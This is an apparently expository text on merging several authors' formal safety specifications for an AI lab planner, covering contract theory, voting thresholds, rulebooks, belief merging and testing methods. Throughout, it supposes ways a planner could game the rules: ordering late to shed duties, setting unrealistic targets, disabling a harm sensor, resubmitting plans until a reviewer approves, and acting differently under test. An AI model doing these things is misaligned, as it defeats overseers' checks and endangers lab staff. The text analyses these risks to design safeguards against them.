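The first formula requires the hood to run on an ordinary day and the heaters to go off on a day with a power cut. The second requires nothing on either day, because it applies only if the power both stays on and fails. That never happens, so every behaviour satisfies it. Tidying a document by putting all the assumptions in one list and all the guarantees in another therefore removes both rules.

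The second formula is weaker even when the assumptions are compatible. Suppose Author 2 had instead assumed that deliveries arrive by noon and required new solvent to be in the cabinet by one o'clock. If a delivery is late, the first formula still requires the hood to run, but the second does not. A planner that orders the supplies could avoid the requirement to run the hood by ordering late.

Engineers call such specifications *contracts* and have a theory of them. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023) defines both operations, calling the first conjunction and the second merging, or strong merging. *Pacti* (2023), which presents a tool for working with contracts, recommends conjunction for requirements that need not apply at the same time and strong merging for those that engineers have to enforce together. Strong merging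 also limits where anyone may use the component. A chip manufacturer can state a temperature range and a voltage range and leave it to the customer to stay within both, but a laboratory can't exclude power cuts in this way.

When the assumptions conflict, strong merging gives a contract that accepts no environment and guarantees nothing. *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) identifies this contract as the top of the ordering, which makes it the loosest contract. The checks for satisfiability and realizability from the previous section would not reveal this, because a specification that allows everything passes both. The organisers should also check whether the assumptions can all be true together.

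Assumptions can defeat a majority vote even if nobody combines them wrongly. If three of five authors assume that the power stays on, their specifications hold trivially in a power cut, whatever the system does. The majority vote then allows anything, even if the other two authors wrote careful rules for power cuts. Conjunction would still enforce those rules.

### A shared vocabulary

Specifications can be merged only if they describe the same things. Incer and colleagues build every contract on one fixed universe of behaviours. In *A Few Considerations on Structural and Logical Composition in Specification Theories*, Legay and Wąsowski (2011) describe conjunction as combining different views of the same system, and note that specifications with different sets of actions may first need a common set. To extend an author's specification to actions she never mentioned, the organisers must decide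 whether she allows them. If they assume she does, they again count her silence as approval.

The names have to match as well. *Compositionality for Quantitative Specifications* (Fahrenberg, Křetínský and colleagues, 2014) defines a conjunction of two plain action labels only if they are identical, so a tool could not combine "seal" with "close" even if both specification writers meant the same action. The paper also allows labels with more structure. One label can be a special case of another, as coffee is of beverage, and labels for the same action can carry overlapping time limits. If one specification requires an action to take between two and four minutes and another allows at most five, the combined specification requires between two and four.

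A mismatch of this kind at least produces an error message. It is worse if two authors use the same word differently. If one takes "closed" to mean that a lid rests on the flask and another takes it to mean that the lid is clamped, their formulas combine without an error, and a vote counts the two authors as agreeing. The organisers therefore need to supply definitions along with the names.

But specifications that share a vocabulary can also all omit the same thing. In temporal logic, as *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* sets out, a labelling function assigns to each state the basic statements that are true in it, and formulas are built only from those statements. Suppose the world model tracks the position of every bottle, but no label mentions shelves. A day that ends with the acid beside the acetone can then produce the same sequence of labels as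 a day with correct storage. Every formula would then have the same truth value for both days, just as if the world model had no variable for shelves.

One remedy is to collect the vocabulary from the authors before any of them writes a formula. Each would list in plain words the dangers she can think of, along with the terms she needs to describe them, and the organisers would add every term to the common list. Even if only one author thinks of storage, everyone's vocabulary would then include "shelf". The others could infer from the new word that somebody was worried about shelves, so their specifications would no longer be fully independent. Several authors may then copy an excessive worry, but they are also less likely to forget a real danger.

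## What rules lie between unanimity and majority?

With five authors, the only threshold between unanimity and a majority is four of five. Other rules also depend on how bad a harm would be, how much the organisers trust each author, or what a person thinks of a disputed plan.

### Four of five

Under a four-of-five rule, the laboratory's robot may pour, because only Author 2 forbids it. In the earlier example where any author might rule out the whole task, the chance of deadlock falls from 23% to 2.3%. But the lone author who remembered the shelf loses her veto. Where some hazards are much harder to spot than others, about eight more hazards in every hundred get through than under conjunction.

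A planner can treat the threshold as permission to draw one objection per plan. Once a plan breaks one clause of an author's specification, it can break her other clauses without drawing another objection. Suppose Author 2, who banned pouring, is also the only author who forbids heating a sealed vessel. Any plan that pours may then heat sealed vessels too. The organisers could ask for separate specifications on storage, heating and waste and apply the threshold to each. A storage mistake would then count as an objection even in a plan that pours, but the planner would be allowed one objection on every subject.

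In *Disjunctive Merging*, Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis study a *quota* rule. It keeps the conjunction of all the formulas if some outcome satisfies them together with a fixed constraint. Otherwise, it admits every outcome that satisfies the constraint and at least k of the formulas. They prove that under this rule nobody can get a result that suits her better, on any of three measures, by misreporting what she wants. A specification writer therefore has no reason to exaggerate her prohibitions.

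For a laboratory, the fixed constraint would have to include the day's work. Otherwise an idle robot would satisfy every specification and the threshold would never apply. With the work included, the lone author keeps her veto on every day when the work can be done her way. But when it can't, the threshold replaces the veto on all clauses at once. If the owner orders 40 samples and the conjunction permits only 35, the veto on storage is lost even if the storage clause didn't slow the work. An unrealistic order would therefore remove every veto, and a planner that helps set its own targets could place such an order.

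### A veto for irreversible harms only

A split rule gives every author a veto over irreversible harms and leaves the rest to a majority. Author i writes two specifications, Iᵢ for harms that nobody could undo and Rᵢ for everything else. The merged specification allows a behaviour if it satisfies

I₁ ∧ I₂ ∧ I₃ ∧ I₄ ∧ I₅ and at least three of R₁, …, R₅.

This can separate pouring from the bad shelf, which no threshold could do because each had four approvals and one objection. If Author 2 files his ban on open flasks under R, his colleagues outvote it, but the lone author's storage clause stands if she files it under I.

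The outcome depends on the filing, and both authors could reasonably file the opposite way. Author 2 was worried about vapours, which can ignite and cause a fire that nobody can undo. The storage author may think of a leaking bottle as a mess that somebody mops up.

Occasional misfiling does limited damage. Suppose authors have the usual error rates, 20% for hazards and 10% for safe acts, and misfile one in ten of the irreversible hazards they notice. The split rule then lets through 0.15% of irreversible hazards, compared with 0.03% under conjunction and 5.8% under the majority rule. With mixed difficulty it lets through 7.4%, still close to conjunction's 6.6%. If authors file one in five of their mistaken prohibitions under I, the split rule blocks 10% of safe acts, while conjunction blocks 41%. Systematic misfiling is worse, because authors have good reason to file any clause they think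 important under I. If all five file every clause there, the split rule becomes equivalent to conjunction.

Someone else could sort the clauses, but that would also leave gaps. If the organisers list irreversible harms in advance, the list will omit any they forget. A majority vote on each clause would probably put the storage rule in R, because four of the voters never thought about storage. Doubtful clauses could go into a third group for a person to decide, as *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* recommends.

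A harder problem is that irreversible harm often comes from a combination of reversible acts. Anyone can switch a fume hood back on, and a hot flask of solvent cools down, but heating solvent with the hood off may start a fire. Because each act is reversible, a planner that saves time by doing both needs only a majority for each. The veto clauses should therefore name outcomes, such as a fire or an injury, as well as acts. How well those clauses work then depends on how well the world model predicts the outcomes.

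### Planning with uncertain specifications

A system can score behaviours by how well they satisfy several specifications, instead of sorting them into allowed and forbidden. *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (Shah, Li and Shah, 2019) starts from a finite set of temporal-logic formulas and a probability P(φ) that each formula φ is the true specification. Let s(φ) be 1 if a behaviour satisfies φ and −1 if it does not. The paper proposes four scores for the planner to maximize.

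| Criterion | Score of a behaviour |
|---|---|
| Most likely | s(φ*), where φ* is the formula with the highest P |
| Maximum coverage | Σ s(φ) over all formulas |
| Minimum regret | Σ P(φ) · s(φ) over all formulas |
| Chance constrained | Σ P(φ) · s(φ) over the most probable formulas, added in order until their total probability is at least 1 − δ |

Suppose the organisers give Author 1, who has run laboratories for years, a probability of 0.4 and the other four 0.15 each, and only Author 5 remembers storage. Under the most-likely criterion, the planner may use the bad shelf because only Author 1's formula counts. With δ = 0.2, the chance-constrained criterion needs four formulas to reach 0.8, so it leaves out one of the four equally weighted authors, who may be Author 5. Maximum coverage and minimum regret both favour correct storage, because the bad shelf lowers the coverage score from 5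 to 3 and the regret score from 1 to 0.7. If all five authors had equal probabilities, these two criteria would rank every plan the same way.

Shah and colleagues recommend maximum coverage when the formulas come from several experts, because it satisfies the largest common set. Their example is two culinary experts with strong but differing opinions, who disagree about what they want rather than making mistakes in stating it.

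Maximum coverage can be stricter than a majority vote. If some plan satisfies all five specifications, only such plans get the top score, while the majority rule also allows plans that satisfy only three. It can also be laxer, because it doesn't require a plan to satisfy any minimum number of specifications. In the waste-collection example, the majority rule forbade every plan, but maximum coverage picks one of the five authors' hours, which satisfies that author and overrides the other four. Everaere and colleagues reach the same rule by raising the quota k to the highest value that at least one plan can meet.

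When several plans tie for the best coverage, the planner can choose the most convenient one. Suppose Author 5 requires the acid to be returned to a store on the next floor every evening, and Author 2 forbids carrying acid out of the room. No plan can satisfy both, but dropping either specification leaves four that can be satisfied. The walk to the store takes ten minutes, so a planner trying to process more samples drops Author 5's. The acid then stays beside the acetone, and the planner also ignores every other requirement that only she wrote, because meeting part of a specification earns no credit. A majority vote would allow the same plan, but an organiser who chose maximum coverage to get as close as possible to unanimity might not expect it.

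Shah and colleagues also tried three of the criteria on a robot that sets a dinner table. It had to place eight objects, with the dinner plate, the small plate and the bowl stacked in that order. It had learned probabilities for 25 formulas from 30 demonstrations, and the true formula was only the fourth most likely. The table shows the results of 20,000 simulated runs for each version.

| Criterion | Formulas used | Runs that broke a constraint | Different orders of placing |
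|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.1 | 4 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, δ = 0.3 | 3 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering constraints, so the robot failed about half the time when it relied on that formula alone. The version with three formulas also left out the true one but failed only 13 times, presumably because its other formulas contained the missing constraint. This supports using several specifications. However, the robot gained nothing by stacking the plates wrongly, and a planner that benefits from violating a missing constraint could do far worse. The comparison also did not include maximum coverage.

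### Ranked rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, rank rules by importance, a method they developed for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy. Each rule r assigns every course of events x a number r(x), which is zero if x complies fully and grows with the violation. For a speed limit, the number might be the seconds spent above the limit, and for a collision rule, it might be the kinetic energy that reaches human bodies. A *rulebook* is a finite set of such rules with an order of priority. Course x is at least as good as course y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less. In one example, a car crosses a double line to avoid an obstacle because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing the line.

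The method never rules out every plan, so even if all the options are terrible, the car takes the least terrible one. When the ranking is complete, the planner first keeps only the plans that violate the top rule least, then chooses among those by the next rule, and so on down the list. Researchers in *minimum-violation planning*, who look for the plan that breaks a set of rules as little as possible, use the same order.

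Ranking the alarm rule, the spill rule and the work rule can end the deadlock between them, but only if work ranks above spills. If alarms come first, spills second and work last, the robot arm never pours, because an alarm might sound during any pour and cause a spill. With work above spills, the arm pours, halts after an alarm and sometimes spills. Even then, the planner can satisfy the work rule by pouring once a year, because the rule requires only that the arm always pour again eventually. The arm would then spill hardly anything but do very little work. To prevent this, the owner would have to rank a rule that counts samples.

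A strict ranking has a further weakness when rules can be violated to different degrees. Suppose the top rule scores plans by their predicted probability of causing a fire. No plan brings this probability to exactly zero, so the planner will accept any amount of toxic vapour to reduce it by another billionth. Rounding the probability, or treating everything below some limit as compliance, removes the problem but requires someone to set the limit.

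Adding a rule for a forgotten danger is also awkward. Censi and colleagues show that a new rule is guaranteed to preserve the existing order only if it goes at the very bottom. A storage rule that one author remembers late would then rank below every other consideration, including the number of samples. Placing it higher would mean reconsidering the ranking.

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes rulebooks in which one of two rules can have priority, the two can be equivalent, or they can be incomparable. If the organisers treat each author's whole specification as one rule and leave all five incomparable, a plan is acceptable as long as no other plan satisfies the same authors and at least one more. This requirement is weak because a plan that satisfies only Author 3 passes if no plan can satisfy Author 3 together with anybody else, even if another plan satisfies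 the remaining four. If the organisers instead declare the five rules equivalent, they can add up the violations, and equal weights give maximum coverage again.

The ranking is also a judgement that people must be able to check. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes that rulebooks handle the hierarchy while the car is driving, but that engineers must document it explicitly during design. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) considers another concern, uncertain outcomes.

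### Looking for the nearest compromise

Logicians have studied a related problem called *belief merging*, in which several equally reliable sources contradict one another. *Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) reviews the conditions that a reasonable method should meet. The result has to satisfy a fixed *integrity constraint*, which no source can override. If all the sources are compatible with the constraint and with each other, the result is their conjunction. The method should not favour one of two sources, and rewording a formula without changing its meaning should not change the result.

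When the sources conflict, many methods choose the outcomes that satisfy the constraint and lie closest to what the sources allow. Distance is usually the number of yes-or-no variables that would have to change. A *majority* method can minimise the sum of the distances to all sources. An *arbitration* method can minimise the largest distance first, then the next largest.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez illustrate the difference with four co-owners of a block of flats, who are considering building a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building any two would raise the rent. Two owners want all three and don't mind the rent, one wants nothing built and no increase, and one wants the court and the car park without an increase. Minimising the sum leads to building everything and raising the rent. Arbitration leads to building either the court or the car park and leaving the rent alone.

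Compromise can be dangerous in a safety specification because the nearest outcome may be one that every author forbids. Suppose three authors specify how to treat an acid spill. Author 1 requires bicarbonate, Author 2 an inert absorbent and Author 3 plenty of water, and each forbids the other two treatments. Using bicarbonate is at distance 0 from Author 1 and at distance 2 from each of the others, for a sum of 4. Doing nothing is at distance 1 from all three, for a sum of 3. Both the majority method and the arbitration method therefore leave the spill untreated.

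Everaere and colleagues warn of this using the example of a group of physicians whose prescriptions could be harmful if mixed. They add the condition that the result must be something at least one source allows, whenever the constraint permits that. In the spill example, this leaves the three treatments, any of which would be acceptable.

The distance also depends on which variables the world model includes. If it has one variable for fire and twenty for the positions of bottles, a plan that starts a fire can count as closer to the specifications than a plan that misplaces three bottles. A planner with something to gain from the fire would choose that plan. Weighting the variables would help, but the organisers would again have to decide in advance which harms matter most.

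The integrity constraint may be the most useful part of this theory for a laboratory. The organisers could make the split rule precise by putting every author's clauses on irreversible harm into the constraint and merging only the remaining clauses, by majority or by distance. No compromise could then accept a fire in exchange for fewer misplaced bottles. If the clauses on irreversible harm leave no way to do the work, the constraint is unsatisfiable and the organisers can see the deadlock.

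### Caution in proportion to plausibility

The organisers may trust some authors more than others, and may revise that trust with experience. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. Averaging the members' estimates of the danger amounts to a vote, and it fails if the member with the correct theory is in the minority. Using the highest estimate guarantees that the danger is never underestimated, but a single implausible theory could then block every action.

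One solution is to consider only theories that are plausible enough. Each theory has a *posterior* probability, which combines its initial probability with how well it predicted the data. The system ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps a theory in the cautious set if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The system rejects an action if the probability of harm under any theory in the set exceeds a limit C.

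Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate in the set never falls below the true chance of harm. This holds even when the data are not drawn independently.

Their theories describe the world and are not specifications by different authors, though a theory can include an interpretation of what counts as harm. If we apply the rule to authors' specifications instead, α determines how many authors have a veto, from one to all of them. Suppose the five specifications have posterior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.07 and 0.03. With α = 1, only the most probable specification counts. With α = 0.1, the top three authors have vetoes, and with α = 0.02, all five do. If all five specifications start out equally probable and δ is 5%, α has to be below 1%, so an author keeps her veto until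 the evidence has reduced her specification's probability to about 1%.

Evidence can distinguish the two cases that a vote count could not. Suppose Author 2's specification implies that one pour in a hundred causes harm. After 500 pours without harm, its probability would fall from 20% to about 0.2%, and he would lose his veto. The laboratory has never kept acid beside acetone, so it has no such evidence against the storage author's specification, and she keeps her veto. If her specification implies one accident in a thousand days, even a year of storing the bottles side by side without an accident would lower its probability only from 20% to about 15%. Each clause should have its own probability, though, or Author 2's mistake about pouring would discredit everything else he wrote.

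The guarantee holds only if the true theory is on the list. If each of the five authors forgot a different danger, none of the five specifications is the true one. If they all forgot the same danger, no value of α will correct the omission.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten actions, where a very high reward makes the machine explode and ends the game. Profit therefore comes with danger, as it does for a planner that saves time by skipping precautions. With α near 0, the system rejected almost every action, so it rarely set off an explosion but earned little. It rejected few actions with α near 1, and explosions were common. At intermediate values, the method did about as well as averaging the theories, which is a form of weighted vote, sometimes with more explosions and sometimes with fewer. The experiment offers little evidence that the method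 beats a weighted vote in practice, though the weighted vote has no comparable guarantee.

An optimizer could exploit the limit C because it applies to each action separately. If C is 0.1 and each of 25 actions carries exactly that risk, the chance of at least one explosion is about 93%. A planner rewarded for risk would tend to choose actions at the limit, so a laboratory should set the limit for the whole day.

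The planner could also interfere with the evidence, for example by disabling the gas sensor that records harm. Bengio and colleagues point out that a theory of actual harm and a theory of recorded harm make the same predictions until the recording first fails. With a small α, both are therefore likely to remain in the set until then, and if tampering counts as harmful under the theory of actual harm, the system can refuse the first attempt. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to keep an agent from learning loopholes in the risk estimate and how to limit the downsides of too much caution.

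### Stopping to ask

Any disagreement among the specifications can also be a reason to consult a person. The simplest referral rule allows a plan if all five specifications allow it, forbids it if none does, and otherwise requires the AI to stop and ask. If one author objects to pouring and another to the acid's place on the shelf, a reviewer can look at the laboratory and ask both for their reasons, and so tell the sound objection from the mistaken one.

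A robot can also choose which questions to ask a teacher. The robot in *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020) keeps probabilities for many formulas, sets a table in the way it is least sure is acceptable, and asks the teacher whether it was. One reason for asking is that a robot trying to satisfy many candidate formulas at once may restrict itself too much. In a study with human teachers, the robot's final probabilities matched the intended task with an average similarity of 0.86 out of 1. In a laboratory, the robot should show the doubtful plan in a simulation instead of carrying it out.

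At the usual error rates, at least one author objects to 41% of safe acts. If a day has 30 safe acts and each question takes ten minutes, the staff spend about two hours answering while the work waits. The delay shrinks if each answer is used to amend the specification, so that nobody has to ask twice about pouring. Since stopping halfway through a reaction can be dangerous, the system should settle disagreements before starting one.

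The robot-training method assumes that the teacher's answers are always right. But the capture-the-flag experiment found that reviewers of formal specifications tend to approve them, which can undo the benefit of asking a reviewer. At the usual rates, the authors disagree on 67% of hazards. A reviewer who wrongly approves 30% of those lets through 20% of all hazards, which is no better than a single author. To match a plain majority vote, the reviewer can wrongly approve at most about 8.6% of those disputed hazards.

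The organisers can guard against wrong approvals by giving the reviewer less power. If the system forbids whatever three or more authors reject and asks her only when one or two object, her approval can never let through a hazard that the majority rule would have stopped. With the same 30% rate of wrong approvals, the share of hazards that get through falls from 5.8% to 1.8%, or from 18.9% to 10.3% with mixed difficulty. The number of questions about safe acts hardly changes.

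A capable planner can still get a hazardous plan past the reviewer in two ways. It can look for a plan whose danger all five authors missed, so that none of them objects and the reviewer is never consulted. It can also keep submitting variants of a plan until she approves one. A reviewer who wrongly approves 10% of hazardous plans has a 65% chance of approving at least one of ten, if her mistakes are independent. The system should therefore show her the plans she has already refused, and each refusal should also cover close variants.

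## How can one find out which rule a set of specifications needs?

The right rule depends on how often authors miss hazards, how often they forbid safe acts, and how much their mistakes overlap. The organisers can estimate these figures for a new group of authors before the AI system starts work. Every method below relies on the world model, so none of them will detect a danger that the model can't represent.

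### Asking a solver where two specifications differ

A solver can search for a behaviour that one specification allows and another forbids. In the original laboratory example, Author 1 forgot about storage and Author 2 banned having two flasks open. A search for days that Author 1 allows and Author 2 forbids could return a day with pouring or a day that ends with acid beside acetone. The search doesn't show which author is wrong, so a person has to judge each day. Author 1 has made a permissive error if the day is harmful, and Author 2 has made a restrictive error if it is acceptable.

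For behaviours that end, such as a day's work, *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes two ways to search for a trace that satisfies exactly one of two formulas. One turns both formulas into automata and runs them side by side. The other works through the formulas step by step and returns the shortest such trace, which makes the judge's task easier. If no such trace exists, the specifications are equivalent. The search can also skip traces that are impossible in a given environment, but a mistaken world model could then hide a real difference.

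Roy and Huang use these queries to find a formula that a person has in mind but can't write. Their program keeps every formula up to a certain size that fits the person's answers, and each new answer eliminates at least one. In tests on 36 target formulas, it found every target when it compared all the remaining candidates, up to 5.1 million of them. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 questions, or 2.5 when only possible traces counted. But the answers came from a simulated teacher that never made a mistake, and the right formula was always among the candidates. If all five authors forgot about storage, the right specification is not among the five, and comparing them won't reveal it.

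*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) compares several formulas at once. For each formula, the system finds traces that only that formula accepts and traces that it rejects but another formula accepts. Language models judge these traces against the original text, and the generators that wrote the formulas then revise them. Formulas written from real documents often differ. Four generators wrote equivalent formulas for 86.7% of the entries in a set of short robot instructions, but for only 25% of the sections in a set of Virginia driving laws, where sections averaged 273 words.

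After revision, the system settled on formulas for 107 of 108 laws, and one of those formulas was trivially true. For each of the other 106, human raters looked at one trace that the formula forbade, and in 17 cases the majority did not confirm that the trace broke the law. Some of those 17 formulas are probably too restrictive, although the raters were told to confirm a violation only when they were sure. Saha and colleagues accept the risk that all the generators agree on the same wrong formula, because they found this much rarer than agreement on a correct one.

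Human judges make mistakes too. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers that Greenman and colleagues had collected from people matching traces to formulas. Correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones, except in some cases where the trace violated the formula. It is therefore better to show judges a simulation of the day and ask whether the day is acceptable than to ask whether it satisfies a formula.

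The judges' answers give estimates of both error rates, but the raw estimates are biased because the disputed cases leave out hazards that every author caught. If each of five authors independently misses 20% of hazards, each will have missed about 30% of the disputed ones. The organisers can correct for this by also judging a sample of days that all five specifications forbid. The solver may also return twenty versions of the same pour, so the organisers can count just one example for each clause that causes a disagreement.

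To choose between two rules, the organisers need only look at the days on which the rules differ. For conjunction and the majority rule with five authors, these are the days with three or four approvals. If an accident is 100 times as bad as a blocked task, conjunction has the lower expected loss when more than about one in 101 of these days is harmful, provided the sample reflects how often such days occur. If the planner searches hard, the organisers should also ask for the highest-scoring days in this group, since it would choose those.

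### Planted hazards and safe tasks

As in the research experiment proposed earlier, the organisers can keep a secret list of hazards and safe tasks and count how many specifications handle each item correctly. This can reveal a hazard that all five authors missed, which comparing the specifications with each other cannot. The counts also show whether the authors tend to make the same errors. The table gives the expected results for 100 planted hazards in the earlier examples of equal and mixed difficulty. In both examples, the average author misses 20 hazards.

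| Authors who miss the hazard | Hazards, equal difficulty | Hazards, mixed difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 62 |
| 1 | 41 | 16 |
| 2 | 20 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 7 |

A hundred hazards are enough to tell these two patterns apart, but not to prove that a rule almost never fails. Roy and Huang give a bound that applies here. If a fixed specification passes P random tests without an error, then with confidence 1 − δ its error rate on cases drawn the same way is at most

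ln(1/δ) / P

If conjunction stops all 100 planted hazards, the organisers can be 95% confident only that it lets through no more than 3% of hazards. Confirming the 0.032% rate expected if the specifications fail independently would take more than 9,000 hazards without a failure. The specification also has to stay fixed during the test. If its authors amend it in response to the results, they need new hazards to test it.

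*Mutation testing* produces test cases automatically. Software engineers use it to check whether their tests would detect a fault, by making small changes to a program and seeing whether any test fails. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applies it to formal specifications of programs. A changed program, or mutant, that still meets the specification may reveal a gap in it. For example, one program was supposed to list every element that two lists have in common. Its specification required every listed element to be in both lists but didn't require every common element to be listed, so a mutant that always returned an empty list passed.

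Across 794 programs, the specifications rejected an average of 82% of mutants. Amaral and colleagues examined 284 of the survivors by hand, which took one person eight hours. They traced 77 to five weak specifications and found that 157 behaved exactly like the original program. They could not reach a conclusion about the other 50.

For the laboratory, the organisers could take safe days and change one step at a time, such as by swapping two bottles or leaving a flask open. A person would need to check any altered day that enough specifications allow, because many changes are harmless. *SpecRL* has a language model propose wrong results that a weak specification is likely to accept, such as values just past a limit, and scores the specification by the share it rejects. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) uses a similar score. The paper compares its score with human judgements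 of 20 specifications, including 66 pairwise comparisons, and concludes that the score is reliable.

The changes should come from the laboratory's work rather than the text of the specifications, because altering existing clauses can't reveal a missing one. Maji tested formulas by altering the limits and comparisons they already contained. When both models had received the same list of extracted facts, and so had no chance to disagree, these tests still caught every altered formula.

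Planted hazards may also be easier to handle than real ones. In the early 1970s, Harlan Mills proposed planting artificial defects in software to estimate how many real ones remained. The method requires planted and real defects to be equally easy to find, but John Musa and co-authors later objected that planted ones are much easier to find. Amaral and colleagues found that specifications were significantly better at rejecting mutants based on standard changes from other programming languages than at rejecting those based on actual bug fixes.

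Whoever plants a hazard in the laboratory has already thought of it, so the planted hazards will underrepresent those that most people overlook. If 20% of real hazards are hard but only 10% of planted ones are, conjunction will appear to let through 3.3% instead of 6.6%. Organisers also tend to choose safe tasks that look dangerous, which makes the authors seem more restrictive than they are on an ordinary day. Both biases favour a lower threshold than the laboratory needs. Using accidents and near misses from other laboratories would reduce the first bias, because the organisers did not invent them.

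### Estimating the hazards that nobody listed

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Software engineers adapted this *capture–recapture* method to inspections, where several people search a document for defects. Petersson, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, say the method was introduced to software inspections in 1992.

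If two authors list n₁ and n₂ hazards and m₂ hazards are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n₁ · n₂ / m₂

Suppose one author lists 40 hazards, another lists 30, and 24 hazards are on both lists. The second author found 24 of the first author's 40, or 60%. If she also found 60% of all hazards, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. Together the lists contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 hazards, which leaves an estimated four that neither author listed.

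The formula assumes that the authors work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. If the brief makes every author miss ten further hazards, the lists are the same and the estimate is still four, but the true number is 14. Hazards that are only hard to find cause the same kind of error. In the mixed example, suppose there are 100 hazards. Each author would list 80 on average, and 73 would be on both lists. The combined list would have 87 hazards and miss 13, but the formula estimates a total of 87.7, which would mean that the list misses fewer than one. The estimate is too low because the authors tend to find the same easy hazards, and the formula gives a lower total when the lists overlap more.

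Authors who use different methods can cause the opposite error. If one works from accident reports and another from equipment manuals, their lists may overlap less than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too high. Overestimating is usually less harmful, since it only leads to more searching.

Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested several versions of the method on requirements documents that professionals had inspected at NASA. They ran the estimators on every possible group of inspectors and compared the results with the number of known defects. The median estimates were consistently too low, and no estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the best choice was a *jackknife* estimator that allows for some defects being harder to find than others.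 Estimators of this type had median errors between 5% and 16%. The known total would not include defects that nobody noticed, so the real shortfall could be larger.

The simplest jackknife estimates the total number of hazards as the number on the combined list plus (n − 1)/n times the number that only one of the n authors listed. For five authors in the mixed example, it estimates 6.6 unlisted hazards, which happens to be exactly right. If authors miss the hard hazards 95% of the time instead of 80%, it estimates 3.3 unlisted hazards when there are about 15. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also attribute underestimates to assumptions that software development does not fully meet, and propose a correction based on experience. A new laboratory has no such experience, so its organisers should treat the estimate of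 four as a minimum.

### Searching the draft in simulation

None of these methods shows what a capable planner would do with the gaps. To find out, the organisers can run a strong optimizer in a simulated laboratory under each candidate rule, increasing the number of plans it compares. For each number of plans, they record how often it chooses a harmful one and how many tasks it can't complete. They have to judge harm by the secret list and human review, because the optimizer only chooses plans that satisfy the merged specification.

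With more search effort, harm should rise, but fewer tasks should be lost because the optimizer finds ways round mistaken prohibitions. A conflict check can then show whether the tasks still lost are impossible or the search was too weak. Ye and colleagues observed this kind of resourceful search in coding agents, which avoided algorithms that were hard to prove correct by writing simpler programs that met the same specifications. That was legitimate in a benchmark, but a planner that meets a laboratory's specification in a simpler way may have dropped a precaution that nobody wrote down.

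A second optimizer should look directly for permitted harm, ignoring the number of samples. This can uncover gaps that are unprofitable to exploit now but might become profitable when the owner changes the target or the price of a chemical.

If a search finds a harmful plan, the result is conclusive as far as the simulation is accurate, but finding none proves much less. If a random search compares a million permitted plans and none is harmful, the harmful share could still be as high as three in a million at 95% confidence. At that rate, a planner that compares ten million plans would almost certainly encounter a harmful one. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that finding no risks through *red-teaming*, in which evaluators deliberately look for failures, does not imply that the risks are low, and that the results depend on who is on the team, how many rounds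 they run and what tools the system has. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release.

They also warn that a system might recognise a test and behave differently during it. The organisers should therefore use several search programs instead of only the planner they intend to deploy. When a search finds a gap, they can close it and search again, but they need fresh hazards for each round, because reusing the old ones would only confirm that they have fixed the gaps they already knew about.

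### What agreement allows a safety case to claim

A *safety case* is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Dalrymple and colleagues want one that gives quantitative guarantees, and they multiply the failure rates of redundant components only when the failures are independent. Likewise, multiplying the specification authors' error rates to conclude that conjunction lets through 0.032% of hazards is valid only if their errors are independent.

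If five authors each miss 20% of hazards and there is no evidence that their misses are independent, we can conclude only that conjunction lets through at most 20%, because all five might miss the same ones. The majority rule could let through a third of all hazards, more than a single author would, if every missed hazard is missed by exactly three of the five. For safe acts, the majority rule has the stronger guarantee. If each author forbids 10% of safe acts, the majority rule could block up to 17% of them and conjunction up to 50%.

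Evidence about how the authors worked can make independence more plausible, but each kind leaves something open.

| Possible common cause | Evidence that counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | Different people wrote separate briefs from the owner's needs | The owner may have forgotten a danger |
| Hazard list | Authors started from different sources, such as accident reports and manuals | The sources may share a gap |
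| Training | Authors have different teachers and professions | Some misconceptions are common everywhere |
| Tools | Authors used different languages, editors and AI models | Different AI models may still make the same mistakes |
| Copying | Records show no contact, and a check finds no borrowed text | Authors may reach the same error separately |

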